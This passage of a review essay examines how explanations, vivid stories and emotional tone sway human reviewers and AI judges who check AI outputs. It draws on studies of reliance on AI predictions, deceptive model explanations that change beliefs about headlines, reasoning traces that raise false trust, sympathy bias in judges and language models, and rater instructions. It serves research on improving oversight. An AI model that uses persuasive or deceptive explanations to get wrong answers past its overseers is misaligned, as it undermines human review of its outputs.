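Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = .44), but with 80 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more. That is roughly five percentage points for people who are right about 70% of the time on 20 cases, so the experiment could have missed a drop as large as the one in fallacy detection.

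Reliance did differ between conditions (p = .03). People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The increase for the persuasive explanation was not quite significant (p < .09), and reliance tapered off with the extreme one. Marusich and colleagues had expected reliance to keep rising as the explanations became more persuasive.

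If the AI is usually right, following it more often should improve accuracy, unless people mostly do so when it is wrong. Suppose an explanation raises reliance by a percentage points on right predictions and b points on wrong ones. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy changes by

0.7a − 0.3b

If reliance rises by 5 points on both right and wrong predictions, accuracy rises by 2 points, which is too little for this experiment to detect. If reliance rises by 3 points on right predictions and 7 on wrong ones, accuracy doesn't change.

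In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at sensing when to ignore it. About 30% of the people who saw only the prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive or extreme explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so both patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

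People also took longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations. This may be mostly reading time, because the text appeared word by word at an average of about 16 words per second, several times faster than most people read, and timing started only after the last word appeared. Whatever the cause, the delay would be noticeable in a review process that handles hundreds of outputs.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of vividness. The extreme and neutral explanations were of similar length, but the extreme ones were more colorful and the researchers had also asked for bad arguments in them. If people relied less on the extreme explanations, the tone might have put them off, or they might have noticed the poor reasoning.

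### Explanations that defend a wrong answer

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied how adding an explanation changes the effect of a wrong verdict. In their preregistered experiment, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then called each headline true or false, and people could revise their rating. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. The system gave 289 people only a verdict and gave the other 300 a reason as well, written by GPT-3, an early language model.

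| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong verdict on belief | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a false explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the wrong verdicts more than 40% more influential, for both kinds of headline.

For false headlines, belief depended partly on whether the explanation logically supported the verdict, so people were not simply accepting any verdict followed by some text. When the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if everything in it were true, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less, which is about as much as an explanation added to belief on average. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .13).

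False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this could be due to novelty and emotional content, which may also help fake news spread. But the honest and false explanations did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so a difference in emotional tone seems unlikely.

A simpler possibility is that false explanations had more room to change people's ratings. Someone who correctly rates a false headline at 2 can move down by only one point after reading an AI explanation that it is false, but up by three after reading one that it is true. If most people's initial ratings lean toward the truth, false explanations will cause larger changes even when they are no more persuasive than true ones.

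Concrete detail could also play a part, because the researchers did not control for it. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". In the honest explanation, the organization denied having said anything about such an event. The false explanation described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh. An event that never happened leaves little to describe truthfully, so a fabricated story may often be more vivid than its correction. Testing the effect of detail would require false explanations that make the same claim with and without it. Danry and colleagues did not run this test, and they leave the influence of emotional appeals to future research.

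*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives a sample of 1,192 because it also counts people who judged trivia. The researchers marked one of its example items, "The black box in a plane is black", as true. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the explanation they classed as deceptive was the correct one. This mistake does not affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

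### Judging answers that people cannot check

Reviewers often lack the knowledge or time to check an AI's answer, so they may have only its explanation to judge by. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problems.

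Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produced while working on the problem, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards by a different model, and the last saw arguments for and against it.

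| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept an answer whether or not it is right. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but acceptance of right answers by about 14.

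The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation. It was 43.9% with the one-sided argument, 41.9% with the reasoning trace and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. The researchers attribute the high figure without an explanation to people's limited knowledge, which left them almost guessing. That is plausible, but it also means that every kind of explanation seemed to help.

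None of these differences is reliably established. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so two percentages must differ by about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance, and by more if each person's judgments tend to be similar. The paper's main text includes no significance tests. Half of the problems were also the same for everyone, so a few unusually convincing wrong answers could have strongly affected the results.

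How helpful people found an explanation was a poor guide to whether they judged the answer correctly. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written the argument afterward. They said the same of the actual reasoning trace in only 56.5% of cases. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. They rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

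### Why the results differ

In these experiments, people did not consistently miss more errors when explanations were longer, more persuasive or more emotional. Differences between the tasks could explain part of this.

In the fallacy experiment, the error was in the text that the researchers rewrote, so loaded words could hide it directly, and nothing outside the text could reveal it. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the facts about the student or worker stayed on the screen in a plain table, so people could ignore the explanation entirely. People also couldn't fully see why the wrong predictions were wrong, as when a promising student failed anyway. Even a perfectly attentive person would have missed many of these errors, which left fewer that the explanation's style could cause people to miss.

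A reviewer can find the mistaken 4% in the insulin warning just by reading carefully, as with the fallacies. If the AI had instead miscounted the affected users in the test records, the reviewer would need those records to catch the mistake, and the wording of the warning might matter less.

Feedback could also have protected people. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every choice whether they had been right, so someone misled by a grandly worded explanation about a worker's investments could learn to discount the next one. Participants in the other three experiments didn't get this feedback, and reviewers often don't either, since nobody tells them about the errors they missed. The researchers have published their data, so it should be possible to check whether the explanations influenced people more in the first few predictions than in the last few.

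The stakes were low in all of these studies. Only Palod and colleagues paid people for correct judgments, and their participants still accepted about half of the wrong answers. This doesn't show that incentives are useless, because paying people doesn't give them the knowledge to solve an exam problem. Incentives might help more with errors that people can find by reading carefully, like those in the fallacy experiment.

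The stronger manipulation did not have a larger effect. Adding loaded language lengthened arguments by only four or five words on average, but it made fallacies harder to name. The extreme explanations of predictions were much more blatant, yet people relied on them no more than on the neutral ones. Readers may resist a style they recognize as an attempt to influence them. If so, a single "tragically" in a warning could be more of a problem than Maria's whole story, because the reviewer is less likely to be on guard. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

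### Does vividness add anything to an explanation?

Most of this evidence is about whether people see an explanation. Danry and colleagues found that a wrong verdict influences people more when it comes with a reason, and Palod and colleagues found that people accept more right answers when they see an explanation. Neither experiment varied how vivid the explanation was, and the exam explanations were mostly equations, so neither result is evidence that vivid wording makes people miss errors.

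Only Marusich and colleagues compared a bare prediction with both plain and colorful explanations. Adding a plain explanation produced the clearest increase in reliance, and making it more colorful did not increase reliance further. The fallacy experiment suggests that emotional wording has its own effect, because people read an argument in every version. But some of the added sentences changed the content, and the experiment included no sound arguments for comparison.

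An experiment could separate the effect of explanations from the effect of vividness by showing reviewers four versions of each AI verdict. For the insulin app, the first would say only "Do not release the update yet." The second would add the rounding rule and the number of people harmed. The third would also include a dull account of one test user, and the fourth would replace that account with a vivid one containing the same facts. Half of the verdicts should be wrong, and reviewers should not know which half. Comparing results for the first two versions would measure the effect of the explanation, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of vividness.

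Such an experiment would have to be large. It would need about 635 judgments of wrong verdicts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 91% to 86%. It would need as many judgments of correct verdicts to show whether reviewers had become worse at spotting errors or only more lenient.

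## Are trained experts and AI judges less affected?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers. A company could instead leave the decision about the insulin update to a trained expert or an AI judge. Courtroom judges are a good test of expertise because their oaths require them to put aside their feelings about the people in a case (Rachlinski, 2015, *Heart Versus Head*).

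### Federal judges and a sympathetic defendant

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding an army that attacked civilians. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that the officer's support was "specifically directed" at the crimes.

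The researchers varied the defendant and the precedent. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to run a reconciliation commission. The others read about Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the court and showed no remorse. Each judge also received one of two real precedents (earlier decisions by the same court), one supporting the conviction and the other supporting its reversal. Judges may legitimately follow such a precedent even though it isn't binding, but the defendant's behavior after the war had no bearing on the legal question.

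The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's character. Judges upheld the two defendants' convictions at rates that differed by 45 percent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character, so a company can't rely on reviewers' written justifications to reveal this kind of influence.

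The researchers later gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 2024). The students responded to the law and not to sympathy, the opposite of what the judges did.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then put the same case to GPT-4o. The differences they report between the groups imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

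| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Three judges voted to reverse the conviction but gave reasons for upholding it, so the figures for judges use corrected data. After the correction, the gap between the two defendants is about 37 percentage points.

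There were only 31 judges, and nearly all of the sympathy effect comes from the cases where the precedent supported conviction. In those cases, 4 of 10 judges upheld the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, Horvat, and all 7 upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic one. When the precedent supported reversal, the figures were 5 of 6 and 7 of 8. Judges therefore upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent was on his side, which is hard to explain except by chance.

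In later studies, the finding that precedent hardly moves judges in these experiments has held up better than the finding that sympathy moves them a great deal. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) ran a preregistered experiment with 61 federal judges, using a car accident case, and found no evidence of a sympathy effect and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. In Spamann's *Judges in the Lab* (2021), 299 judges from seven countries decided an international criminal appeal. The effect of precedent was again barely detectable, and the estimate was smaller than the one for irrelevant facts about the defendant.

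Training clearly does not make people immune to vivid and personalized framing, but it is also unclear whether it makes them more susceptible. Holste and Spamann (2025) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that we are likely to learn about real courts only from fairly realistic experiments with real judges as participants. Similarly, an experiment with online workers may not predict how a physician would review an AI system's diagnosis.

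### The same case before language models

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions of the case. These 100 runs show how much one model's answers vary, so they are not comparable to decisions by 100 different judges. GPT-4o upheld the conviction 98% of the time when the precedent supported it and 76% when the precedent supported reversal. It upheld the conviction 90% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and 84% for the unsympathetic one, which was not a significant difference. The judges upheld it more often for the unsympathetic defendant.

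The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o respond more like the judges. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too, its answers mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but treated it as no excuse. When they asked it to assess the verdict as a legal scholar, it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran describe this as closer to the human judges because sympathy now affected the model's answers, but the effect they report is in the opposite direction from the judges'.

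They also tested six other models, each at two settings for how random its answers are:

| Model | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|
| o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro | None at either setting |
| Llama 4 Scout | Same direction as the judges at both settings |
| GPT-4.1 | Same direction as the judges at one setting, none at the other |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opposite direction at one setting, none at the other |

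All the models that showed a sympathy effect could read the full case file, while GPT-4o had to work from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have removed subtle signs of the defendant's character. That is unlikely because those signs appeared only in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. More probably, the models differ in how they respond to sympathy, or some of the effects are noise, since two effects disappeared when only the randomness setting changed.

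Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect, but that alone doesn't make it a good judge. Its rates of upholding the conviction differed from the judges' by an average of 58 to 60 percentage points. A model that always followed the precedent would differ from them by about 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro must have followed it almost every time, even though Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak. A model that does this can't be influenced by sympathy or by a good argument against the precedent.

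Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge. They argue that it decided as the students did, and that few people think students make better judges than professionals. They add that experienced judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. This is a reasonable defense of discretion in general, but it does not show that the judges used that discretion well here. Professionals can be better judges than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. A judge might also have taken Horvat's remorse as evidence about his intentions during the war, but none of the judges gave that reason.

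In the car accident case, the language models that Posner and Saran tested mostly followed the law and ignored sympathy. The human judges responded to neither the law nor sympathy, so replacing them with a model would not have reduced sympathy bias in that case.

### AI judges that compare answers

Most AI judges compare two answers to the same request, often to rank models or produce training data. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested whether emotional tone affects these comparisons. They studied seven language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Typed decision models are much cheaper to run, so companies may use them to judge far more outputs.

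The test of tone used 150 questions, drawn from sets of mathematics and science problems. Each came with two answers meant to be equally correct, one of them clearer and more coherent. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one answer at a time in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. "Accuracy" here means choosing the clearer answer:

| Judges (median) | No added tone | Tone added to the better answer | Tone added to the worse answer |
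|---|---|---|---|
| Typed decision models | 99% | 42% | 100% |
| Language models from 2026 | 97% | 30% | 99% |

The judges therefore marked answers down heavily for emotional tone. If the researchers had added that tone only to the worse answers, the judges would have looked almost perfect, because marking down the emotional answer would have meant choosing the better one.

When the better answer had a cheerful tone, the median 2026 language model kept its verdict 56% of the time, compared with 20% to 25% for the other three tones. Newer models were no more resistant to emotional tone than older ones. Adding emotion to the better answer lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 87% to 71%. Each of the five 2026 models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a much larger drop.

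On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, enthusiastic answers tended to win. The two results are compatible, since Arena's voters judge answers to all kinds of requests, while grief or rage is strange in a solution to a mathematics problem. In one example of the frustrated tone, a comparison of two decimals "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". A human rater might well mark that down too, but Lukassen and colleagues had no human raters for comparison.

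The rewriting may also have made the better answers less clear, and clarity was the main reason they were better. Consistent with this, differences between prompts accounted for about 90% of the variation in whether the language models changed their verdicts, so some rewrites changed nearly every model's verdict and others almost none. The rewrites that changed nearly every verdict may have made the answer itself worse, not just altered its tone. The experiment shows that emotional rewriting can reverse an AI judge's verdict, but tone alone probably accounts for less than the full drop from 97% to 30%.

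### What a weight on vividness would mean

A matched pair can show that an AI judge responds to one feature, but not how much that feature matters relative to others in ordinary answers. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating a judge's perception of which of two answers is clearer, more specific or more correct from its prioritization, which is how much each of these attributes counts toward its overall choice.

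They had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes and, separately, choose the better answer in each pair. For each judge, they then fitted the model

P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, each d records which answer the judge found to have more of an attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant.

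A positive weight on vividness would mean that a judge tends to choose the answer it finds more vivid when the two answers are otherwise equal. Suppose d is 1 when answer A has more of an attribute and −1 when B does, b is 0, and a judge's weights are 0.2 for vividness, 0.5 for specificity and 0.1 for assertiveness. If A is ahead only on vividness, the judge chooses it 55% of the time. If A is ahead on all three, the judge chooses it 69% of the time. Someone who only counted how often vivid answers win would get a figure close to 69% and attribute to vividness an advantage that comes mostly from specificity.

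These weights are only associations, and overlapping or missing attributes can distort them, as in the Chatbot Arena regressions. Cao and colleagues say that the weights describe a judge's behavior, not its internal computation. A positive weight also doesn't show that the judge made a mistake, because many of the pairs have no objectively better answer.

When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of the answers' attributes (excluding two judges whose comparisons depended heavily on which answer came first). Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

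The weights differed considerably between judges but were stable for each one. Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. That would be alarming for a company that uses it to judge medical advice. Anyone who chooses an AI judge is therefore also choosing how much empathy should count, even if they don't intend to.

Developers can change how much weight an AI judge gives each attribute without retraining the model. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the labels in each dataset. This raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on new examples. But many of the labels came from people, so the AI judge could learn their preference for anecdotes, as a reward model can.

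### Victims and people in need

Like donors, AI judges can respond to the people in a story. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025 for the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because something bad happened to them. In both versions of a short story, a student named Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it in one and breaks it in the other. The broken iPad is not evidence about Lucia's character, so the models should rate her character the same in both versions.

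All five models rated Lucia higher when the iPad was broken. The increase ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale and averaged about 1.1, compared with 0.5 for people in an earlier study. This is weak evidence that models have a stronger bias than people, because each average comes from about ten runs of a single story and the earlier study used different wording.

Liu also reports that models, unlike people, did not give a lower rating to an assault victim who had first agreed to intimacy and then wanted to stop. But only the two ChatGPT models gave usable ratings for the assault both with and without this earlier consent. Both gave the victim the maximum score of 9 each time, so a ceiling effect could have hidden a penalty.

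Other irrelevant details affected the models less than they affected people. In human studies, an expert witness's university changed the likelihood of a death sentence by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 points for the four models that answered. So a famous hospital's name on a report might influence a model less than it would a human manager, but the model might judge Maria more favorably than the manager would because she was hurt. That would matter if the company had to decide whether the app or Maria's own mistake caused the overdose.

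In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), 14 language models divided $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. The requests gave different reasons for the need. In one set, the writer couldn't pay the rent because they had been laid off after months of weak sales, had quit in the hope of finding better work, or had been fired after drinking led them to miss shifts. A further version added that the writer had started treatment and was now sober.

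| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Outside cause rather than the person's own choice | +$469 |
| Own choice rather than a stigmatized cause, such as drinking | +$691 |
| Stigmatized cause with an effort to change rather than without | +$795 |

Lukk calls these differences framing effects, but they are not presentation effects in the sense used here, because losing a job to weak sales and losing it to drinking are different events, not two descriptions of one event. Whether the difference should affect a person's share is a question about fairness. The models' answers follow a pattern found in surveys of people, but nobody gave these requests to human participants, so the study doesn't show whether the models reacted more strongly than people would.

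The results for race and gender are more useful for testing an AI judge, because only the names indicated these traits. When a prompt contained identical requests under different names, the median model always split the money equally. When the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. The models may have recognized the obvious version as a test of bias. They may also have treated the claimants equally because they plainly differed in no other way.

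A company that shows an AI judge two nearly identical warnings, one with Maria's story and one without, could get a similarly reassuring result. It should also spread the plain and vivid versions across different cases, so no single prompt makes the comparison obvious.

### Would a model make oversight less biased?

Replacing a person with a model seems more likely to change the bias than to remove it. A manager might approve an answer too readily because it is warm, while an AI judge might reject a sound answer because it sounds upset. These errors wouldn't cancel out, because they affect different answers. If an AI judge screened warnings for the manager, it could discard an accurate but emotional one before any person saw it.

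Sending only the uncertain cases to a person would not solve this problem. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, typed decision models mainly changed verdicts they had been unsure of, so a low probability was a useful warning sign. But giving the better answer an emotional tone reversed even confident verdicts.

A second AI judge would also help less than one might expect. Emotional tone changed a 2026 language model's verdict about 75% of the time on prompts where it had changed a typed decision model's verdict, compared with only 12% on prompts where it had not. A person might make different mistakes from a model, but none of these studies tested people and models working together. The person might also defer to the model, or need less evidence after seeing its recommendation, as in Benk and Miller's experiment.

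An overseer should ignore irrelevant sympathy and still notice facts that matter, and these are separate abilities. Lukassen and colleagues tested the second by breaking the reasoning in the better answer, which should change the verdict. The verdict changed 96% of the time for the median typed decision model and 93% for the median 2026 language model, so the same judges that overreacted to tone were good at noticing broken reasoning. But changing one kind of sensitivity can affect the other. In the war crimes case, telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy didn't make it respond to sympathy, but it did remove the effect of the precedent.

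Before letting a model decide on the insulin update, the company should therefore test how it responds to two kinds of change in the warning. Adding that Maria's son was terrified should not alter the model's estimate of how many users the update would harm. Changing the number of users harmed from 40 to 400, or adding that an overdose can leave someone unconscious, should make the model more cautious. The company needs the second test because a model that always gives the same answer would pass the first, even though it would be useless as an overseer.

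## Which instructions help raters discount presentation?

When people score an AI system's answers, the simplest precaution is to warn them that stories can sway their judgment. Small and colleagues gave donors a similar warning, and the result was not encouraging.

### A warning that lowered donations

In the first study, half of the 121 participants read a short lesson before the charity's letter. It explained that people usually react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, and gave the example of a baby who fell into a well and attracted over $700,000 in donations. These were the average gifts, out of a possible $5:

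| | Letter about one girl | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson almost closed the gap, but only by halving gifts to the girl. It did not significantly change how upset or sympathetic people said they felt, so they may have felt the same sympathy but trusted it less.

Each version had only about 30 people. Judging from the reported statistics, the lesson could have lowered gifts to the girl by between 50 cents and almost $2.50, and it could have changed gifts to statistical victims by roughly a dollar in either direction. The study is therefore better evidence that the lesson reduced gifts to the girl than that it had no effect on gifts to statistical victims.

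People might also have given less because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Readers told that people react "more" to individuals could take this to mean "too much". In the second study, all 99 participants read the lesson, but half read a version worded to say that people react less strongly to statistics. With the original wording, the average gifts were $1.00 for the girl and $1.12 for statistical victims. With the new wording, they were $1.37 and $1.43. None of the differences was significant, but with about 25 people per group, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Because everyone read the lesson, the study also can't confirm that the lesson itself lowers gifts.

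The fourth study replaced the lesson with a warm-up task. Some of the 165 participants solved five arithmetic problems, while others described their feelings about words such as "baby". The girl received $2.34 on average from people who had described feelings and $1.19 from people who had done arithmetic. Statistical victims received $1.45 and $1.54, respectively. Small and colleagues conclude that calculation weakens sympathy for an identified victim. But every participant did one of the two warm-ups, so the questions about feelings may have raised donations to the girl, rather than the arithmetic lowering them.

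Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) included the lesson in their failed replication, *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*. Their participants did not favor the identified victim, so the lesson had no preference to remove. This casts doubt on the original result but is weak evidence about raters who do favor vivid answers.

Other prompts to think harder have had different effects. In *Opportunity Cost in Monetary Donation Decisions to Non-identified and Identified Victims*, reminding people of other uses for their money reduced their willingness to give to unidentified victims more than to identified ones, the reverse of what the lesson did. In a study that Small and colleagues describe, thinking made liberals more generous. They were as willing to help AIDS patients they blamed for their illness as other patients, unless a second task occupied their attention.

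It is uncertain whether a warning makes people less sympathetic, but the risk is real. Players of the *Bad News* game became more skeptical of true and false headlines alike, which is the same kind of failure. A rater who has just read a warning about emotional stories might mark down the long answer about the insulin app, even though it includes the relevant fact that an overdose can leave a user unconscious. The company could mistake this for success, because its raters would no longer favor vivid answers.

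### Scoring correctness first

A more specific instruction would be to score correctness before tone. This is meant to counter the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences judgments of particular qualities. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses the halo effect to explain why raters confuse fluent text with true text.

But raters can fill in two scales and still make only one judgment. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a correlation of .94 between the correctness and overall helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, a public dataset of ratings for training reward models. That doesn't prove a halo effect, since wrong answers are less helpful, but a second score that follows the first so closely adds little information.

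Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people can judge errors independently of style. They had language models write answers in an assertive or a cautious style, and asked online workers only whether each answer contained particular kinds of error. The researchers checked a sample themselves. The workers missed some factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. A different group gave the overall scores, so separating error-checking from overall scoring did not solve the problem.

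In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed workers an answer to a different request from the one on the screen. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to say it contained factual errors, even though their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an impression of the whole answer and let it guide every score. If so, putting the correctness scale at the top of the form won't prevent this, because raters have already read the answer by then. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and training could help, but they did not test this.

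Scoring each quality separately can change an AI judge's results. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), GPT-4 ranked models on accuracy, helpfulness and language. Its language rankings were the same whether it judged the three together or one at a time, but its rankings for accuracy and helpfulness were less consistent. The comparison does not show which method was more accurate.

The main drawback is that rating takes longer, because each extra scale adds a decision. The method also doesn't help a rater who can't check the dose.

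### Asking what a detail adds

Raters could also ask how each striking detail bears on the question, so that they judge each fact separately instead of distrusting stories in general. "The screen showed 12 units where the correct dose was 8" is evidence of an error, while the detail about the kitchen floor is not.

None of these experiments tested which instructions help raters discount presentation, but a related study gives some reason for caution. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people judging answers from an AI that they knew was right most of the time. In their second study, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

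The lists did not help. People who had them chose the right answer 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%. In both main groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports one's existing beliefs.

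The lists of questions may have failed because the AI wrote them. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert. "What does this detail add?" is a simpler question, and a rater can often answer it from the text alone. But the rater has to ask it about each detail, and a rater who already likes the long answer might decide that every detail is important.

### Comparing answers side by side

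A rater who sees the plain answer next to the vivid one can notice that they make the same claims. In Kogut and Ritov's experiments, comparing options removed the advantage of a single identified victim. But Small and colleagues note that people also gave less on average than when they saw only one option, so comparison may have made them less sympathetic as well as more consistent.

Comparing answers also doesn't always stop raters from favoring style. Voters on Chatbot Arena see two answers each time and still tend to choose the enthusiastic one. A rater who must pick a winner between two equally correct answers may have only tone to distinguish them. Allowing ties is a simple remedy. The rater instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) state that equal scores are expected and include the line "Do not force a winner." However,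 tied pairs provide less information for training a reward model, and a lazy rater can tie everything.

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four difficult questions each, with two possible answers per question. Everyone guessed an answer, then discussed the question with an AI whose initial answer was right three times out of four. Before the discussion, half the participants read two arguments by the AI, one for each answer.

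People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time at the end, compared with 69% for the others. The planned tests showed no significant benefit, but in an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the AI had got wrong (p < .001). If both groups did equally well on the rest, the overall gain of 4 points implies a gain of roughly 16 points on those questions. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could miss an improvement like this when its AI system is usually right.

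It is less clear whether the arguments improved people's judgment. The discussion roughly tripled the odds that people who had read the arguments gave to the AI's initial answer, and increased them fivefold among people who had not. Recchia and colleagues found no significant evidence that this difference was larger when the AI was wrong, so the readers may have been more cautious in general. Some people were also lucky. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the AI's initial answer was wrong, but in 20 of these the AI had switched to the right answer during the discussion.

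Two opposing arguments also take longer to read than one, and an overseer who approves single outputs may have nothing to compare them with. Before adopting side-by-side rating, a company could test the same cases singly and side by side, following the design of *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021). Its ten studies, with 9,187 participants, tested the same effects when people judged one aid project, judged two together or had to choose between them.

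### Practice with known answers

Trainers could have raters score both answers in matched pairs, then tell them which differences should have mattered. Unlike a general warning about bias, this feedback gives raters a chance to notice bias in their own scores.

Some indirect evidence suggests that clearer guidelines may help. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the developers clarified their guidelines when raters disagreed about difficult cases, and agreement rose for every quality they measured. For helpfulness, it reached 0.706 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But higher agreement doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate, since raters who all favor anecdotes would also agree with one another. The quality control was also expensive, because the developers and their vendor discarded about half of all the ratings.

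Practice without feedback probably isn't enough. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked values that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The first three values were either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the next seven. Nobody told them whether the first three were right, so people shown wrong values may not have noticed the errors.

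If the vivid answer is always the worse one in practice pairs, raters will learn to reject vivid answers, as they might after a warning. In about half of the pairs with a right answer, the vivid version should be the better one, either because it contains a relevant fact or because the plain version contains an error.

### Written reasons and extra work

Having to write a reason might lead raters to look for a good one before they choose. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told raters to focus on substance and asked them to justify their choices. Only 5.9% of the justifications mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors such as whether an answer agreed with the user. The paper takes this as a sign that the guidance worked. However, the study had no comparison group without the guidance, and written reasons can leave out what influenced a decision, as the federal judges' did.

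Long reasons also take time to write. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) limited reasons to one or two sentences, and they averaged 215 characters, less than half the length of those in the earlier dataset. One sentence is probably enough if raters have to name the fact that decided their choice.

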